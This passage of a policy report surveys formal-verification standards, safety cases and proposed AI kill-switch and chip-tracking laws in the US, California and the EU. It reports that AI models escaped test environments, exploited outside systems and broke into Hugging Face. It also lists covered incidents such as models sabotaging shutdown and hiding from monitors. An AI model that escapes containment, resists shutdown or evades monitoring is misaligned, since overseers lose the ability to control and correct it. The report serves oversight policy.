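- **New firmware**, signed by the manufacturer, could make a chip require licences. An attacker with the chip might disturb its voltage at exactly the right moment to make it accept a false version.

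An owner who doesn't want the limit can also decline the firmware update that would add it, and a chip that never required a licence will keep working without one. Manufacturers could refuse to repair or support such chips, but they could not switch them off.

Old chips will matter less as total computing power grows. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the combined computing power of all installed NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continues, the chips in use today will supply at most a sixteenth of the total in 40 months. But developers also need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, so chips sold without limits may later be able to train models that they can't train now.

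## What do standards and laws require now?

Standards for building aircraft, refineries and security products accept mathematical proof as evidence, and one of them requires it at its highest level. The rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, are much looser. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier models requires a proof that a model is safe.

### Where proof already counts

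Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. At EAL7, the highest of its seven assurance levels, the developer must write a mathematical model of the product's security rules and formal descriptions of what the product does and how its main parts fit together. The developer must also prove that these agree. The proof only has to cover the design, and evaluators use inspection and tests to check that the code follows it. The seL4 proof goes further than EAL7 requires by covering the code itself.

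According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function. Makers of data diodes, which are one-way network links, have obtained EAL7 certificates, which makes sense because a diode has to enforce only one rule. The standard doesn't require companies to aim for EAL7. The buyer, often a government, decides which level to ask for. Under a 2014 agreement, about 30 governments recognise one another's certificates, but in most cases only up to EAL2.

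In aviation, formal verification is optional. Regulators accept the standard DO-178C as one way to show that aircraft software is safe enough, and it requires more evidence when a failure would be more serious. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal verification, provided that the method is sound and they justify every assumption. Some tests on the real flight computer are still required, because a proof about the code can't show that the code and the computer work together. For some of its flight software, Airbus has replaced tests of individual functions with proofs.

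IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, grades each safety function by how reliable it has to be. A function that acts only in emergencies, such as closing a shutdown valve, reaches the third of four levels if it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, and the fourth if it fails in fewer than one in 10,000. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof of software at levels two and three and "highly recommends" it at level four. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must explain why and get the safety assessor to agree, so proof is not strictly mandatory even at level four.

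The standard allows the safety function to run on a programmable device instead of a fixed circuit. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they develop that system to the standard too. If the plant needs to be safer than that, something other than the control system has to provide the safety. The same edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level two and above.

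These standards don't limit how much code can be verified, but cost and difficulty usually do. One of the largest examples is Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its engineers proved that about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code met their specification. That is ten times the size of the original seL4 kernel, but it was ordinary code written to a specification rather than a trained network.

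### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to adapt this approach to neural networks. Its March 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not systems that act without human supervision. In November 2025 the agency issued its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

Under the guidance, the developer first defines the conditions in which the component must work, such as altitude and weather. The developer then shows that the training data cover those conditions, documents the training, and provides evidence that the network will perform well on new data and stay stable when its inputs change slightly. Formal methods are one accepted source of that evidence. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried them on a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, a task that also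 appears in VNN-COMP.

EASA's guidance assumes that the developer freezes the network before approval, so it does not cover a network that keeps learning in flight. EASA can insist on this because an aircraft component performs a narrow function. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could also freeze the weights, but could not list the conditions in which people will use the chatbot.

### What the EU asks of AI developers

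The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate and robust. The people overseeing such a system must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure, which can be entirely in software. The EU has postponed these requirements, so they do not apply yet.

Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the most serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. A developer that signs it must explain why a model's risks are acceptable, how large the margin for error is, and under what conditions the explanation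 would no longer hold. Formal verification could support such an explanation, but the code does not require it.

### Safety cases

This explanation resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

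Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent under test cannot attack outside computers. The claim might rest on four others:

- The agent can reach the network only through a filter. (A proof about the operating system's kernel could support this.)
- The filter blocks every address that is not on a list. (A proof about the filter's code could support this.)
- The computers are wired as the plans show. (Someone has to inspect them.)
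- Staff do not open other connections for convenience. (This takes records, audits and interviews.)

Proof can strongly support the first two claims, but the argument still fails if the fourth is false. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. A good safety case makes the weakest claim easy to find, so people can work on it.

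A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people writing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A model can do harm before release. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A safety case required only at release would have come too late for those incidents. But the developer knows less about what the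 model can do during training than at release, so the safety case would have to depend more on containment than on the model's behaviour.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. It doesn't specify how, so ordinary software would meet the requirement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch of its own and that the company would carry out the government's order.

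The Secretary of Homeland Security could give that order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to consider rules that allow milder steps before a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

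The bill has some large gaps:

- **It covers few companies.** The model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this leaves out a model in its first year on sale, though the department could change the definition.
- **It covers only models offered as a service.** A company that just publishes a model's weights for others to download does not qualify, and could not switch off the copies anyway.
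- **It excludes incidents in testing.** Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach behind the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not apply to the very incident that prompted it.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If there isn't one, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be one of the leaders of the House's new Democratic majority.

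### California's order and recommendations

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told a state agency to report by 16 November on whether several changes to the law would be feasible and effective. One was a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation checking on an ongoing basis that it works. The order does not require anyone to build a switch, although many news reports linked it with one. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived part of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom said that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

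The agency's report recommends requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and giving the state the power to order a shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes this power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and cancel the order when the danger has passed.

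| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Is special hardware required? | No | None specified |
| Who could order a shutdown? | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| When? | After a covered incident | On compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Who checks the switch in advance? | Nobody specified | Developers demonstrate it; the September order had suggested independent checks |
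| What happens after an order? | The company confirms it has complied, and the department verifies this by audit, inspection or other means | The state's emergency office investigates and updates its guidance |
| Can the company appeal? | Yes, to the department and to a federal court | Yes, and it can ask a court to suspend the order |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | Advice to lawmakers |

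California's legislators can propose bills from 7 December, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. The organisations that would do the independent checks are not ready. The September order gives the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving these organisations.

Congress could also limit what California may do. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on AI oversight, would stop states from adding new duties on audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The other author had not agreed to the change.

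The British government has refused to require a kill switch at all.

### Tracking chips

The American proposal closest to becoming law deals with the location of AI chips rather than their use. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on such chips before they leave the country. Exporters would have to report chips that ended up in the wrong place or had their tracking disabled.

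The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add it to the annual defence bill. The Act is likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but neither chamber had yet voted on the final package. The version the article describes would accept either location tracking or a way of monitoring stock.

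The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require new circuits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the bill leaves the method open and that modern AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, as checks based on signal delay require. A chip that reports its position still works wherever it is, so the reporting is not a hardware-enforced limit. For stronger safeguards, the bill only requires a study by the Commerce Department, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

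An industry group that includes NVIDIA had argued that tracking AI chips was untested and might not be technically possible. Shortly before Eastland's report, NVIDIA announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software. This weakens the objection that tracking might be impossible. A smuggler could still disable the software, but NVIDIA would at least know where to look if a chip suddenly stopped reporting its location.

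### For and against a mandate

The best argument for a mandate is that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety measures. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The state's report suggests that officials could assign the auditors instead, which would remove much of that pressure.

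A mandate would also make responsibility clearer. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Without a specific rule, a court in such a case may have to decide what a careful AI developer would have done, with few precedents. If the law required a working shutdown procedure, the court could start with the simpler question of whether the company had one.

Governments may also intervene without a dedicated law, and do so less carefully. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that, according to the sponsors, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. A dedicated law can at least set out who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal.

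Opponents worry about how a shutdown would affect everyone who depends on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that have built a model into their operations. To address it, the federal bill asks the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. But a backup helps only if the customer has prepared and tested it, and if the backup is an earlier version of the same model, it may have the same fault.

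Officials could also misuse the power, for example by shutting down a company that had annoyed the president. Under the federal bill, the first appeal goes to the Secretary who gave the order. The order stays in force during the appeal, which fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can then go to court, but it might have been offline for a week by then. California's recommendations offer better protection, since they set a standard of evidence and let a company ask a court to suspend the order, though a court might suspend an order that was justified.

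A law may demand what nobody can deliver, and this objection is strongest when the law demands proof. If regulators required a proof that a frontier model is harmless, no developer could comply, because nobody can write a formal specification of harmlessness. The law would in effect ban such models. Lawmakers who want a ban should vote for it openly instead of passing it as a technical standard.

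The kill-switch proposals have almost the opposite weakness, because a company could comply without showing very much. The federal bill requires a "technical capability" to shut a model down but doesn't specify how reliable it must be, whereas IEC 61508 sets a numerical reliability target for a refinery valve. Even for a modest target, such as failing less than once in 100 attempts, a developer relying on testing alone would need 299 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the switch meets it. For once in 1,000, the threshold for the valve's third level, it would need almost 3,000.

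Those tests would also have to resemble a real emergency. The bill's list of incidents includes models that sabotage a shutdown or hide from a monitor, so a drill with a cooperative model would be a poor test of the cases the law is meant to cover. Independent checkers would need to let a capable model, or people playing its part, try to defeat the switch, much as the red team did with DARPA's helicopter.
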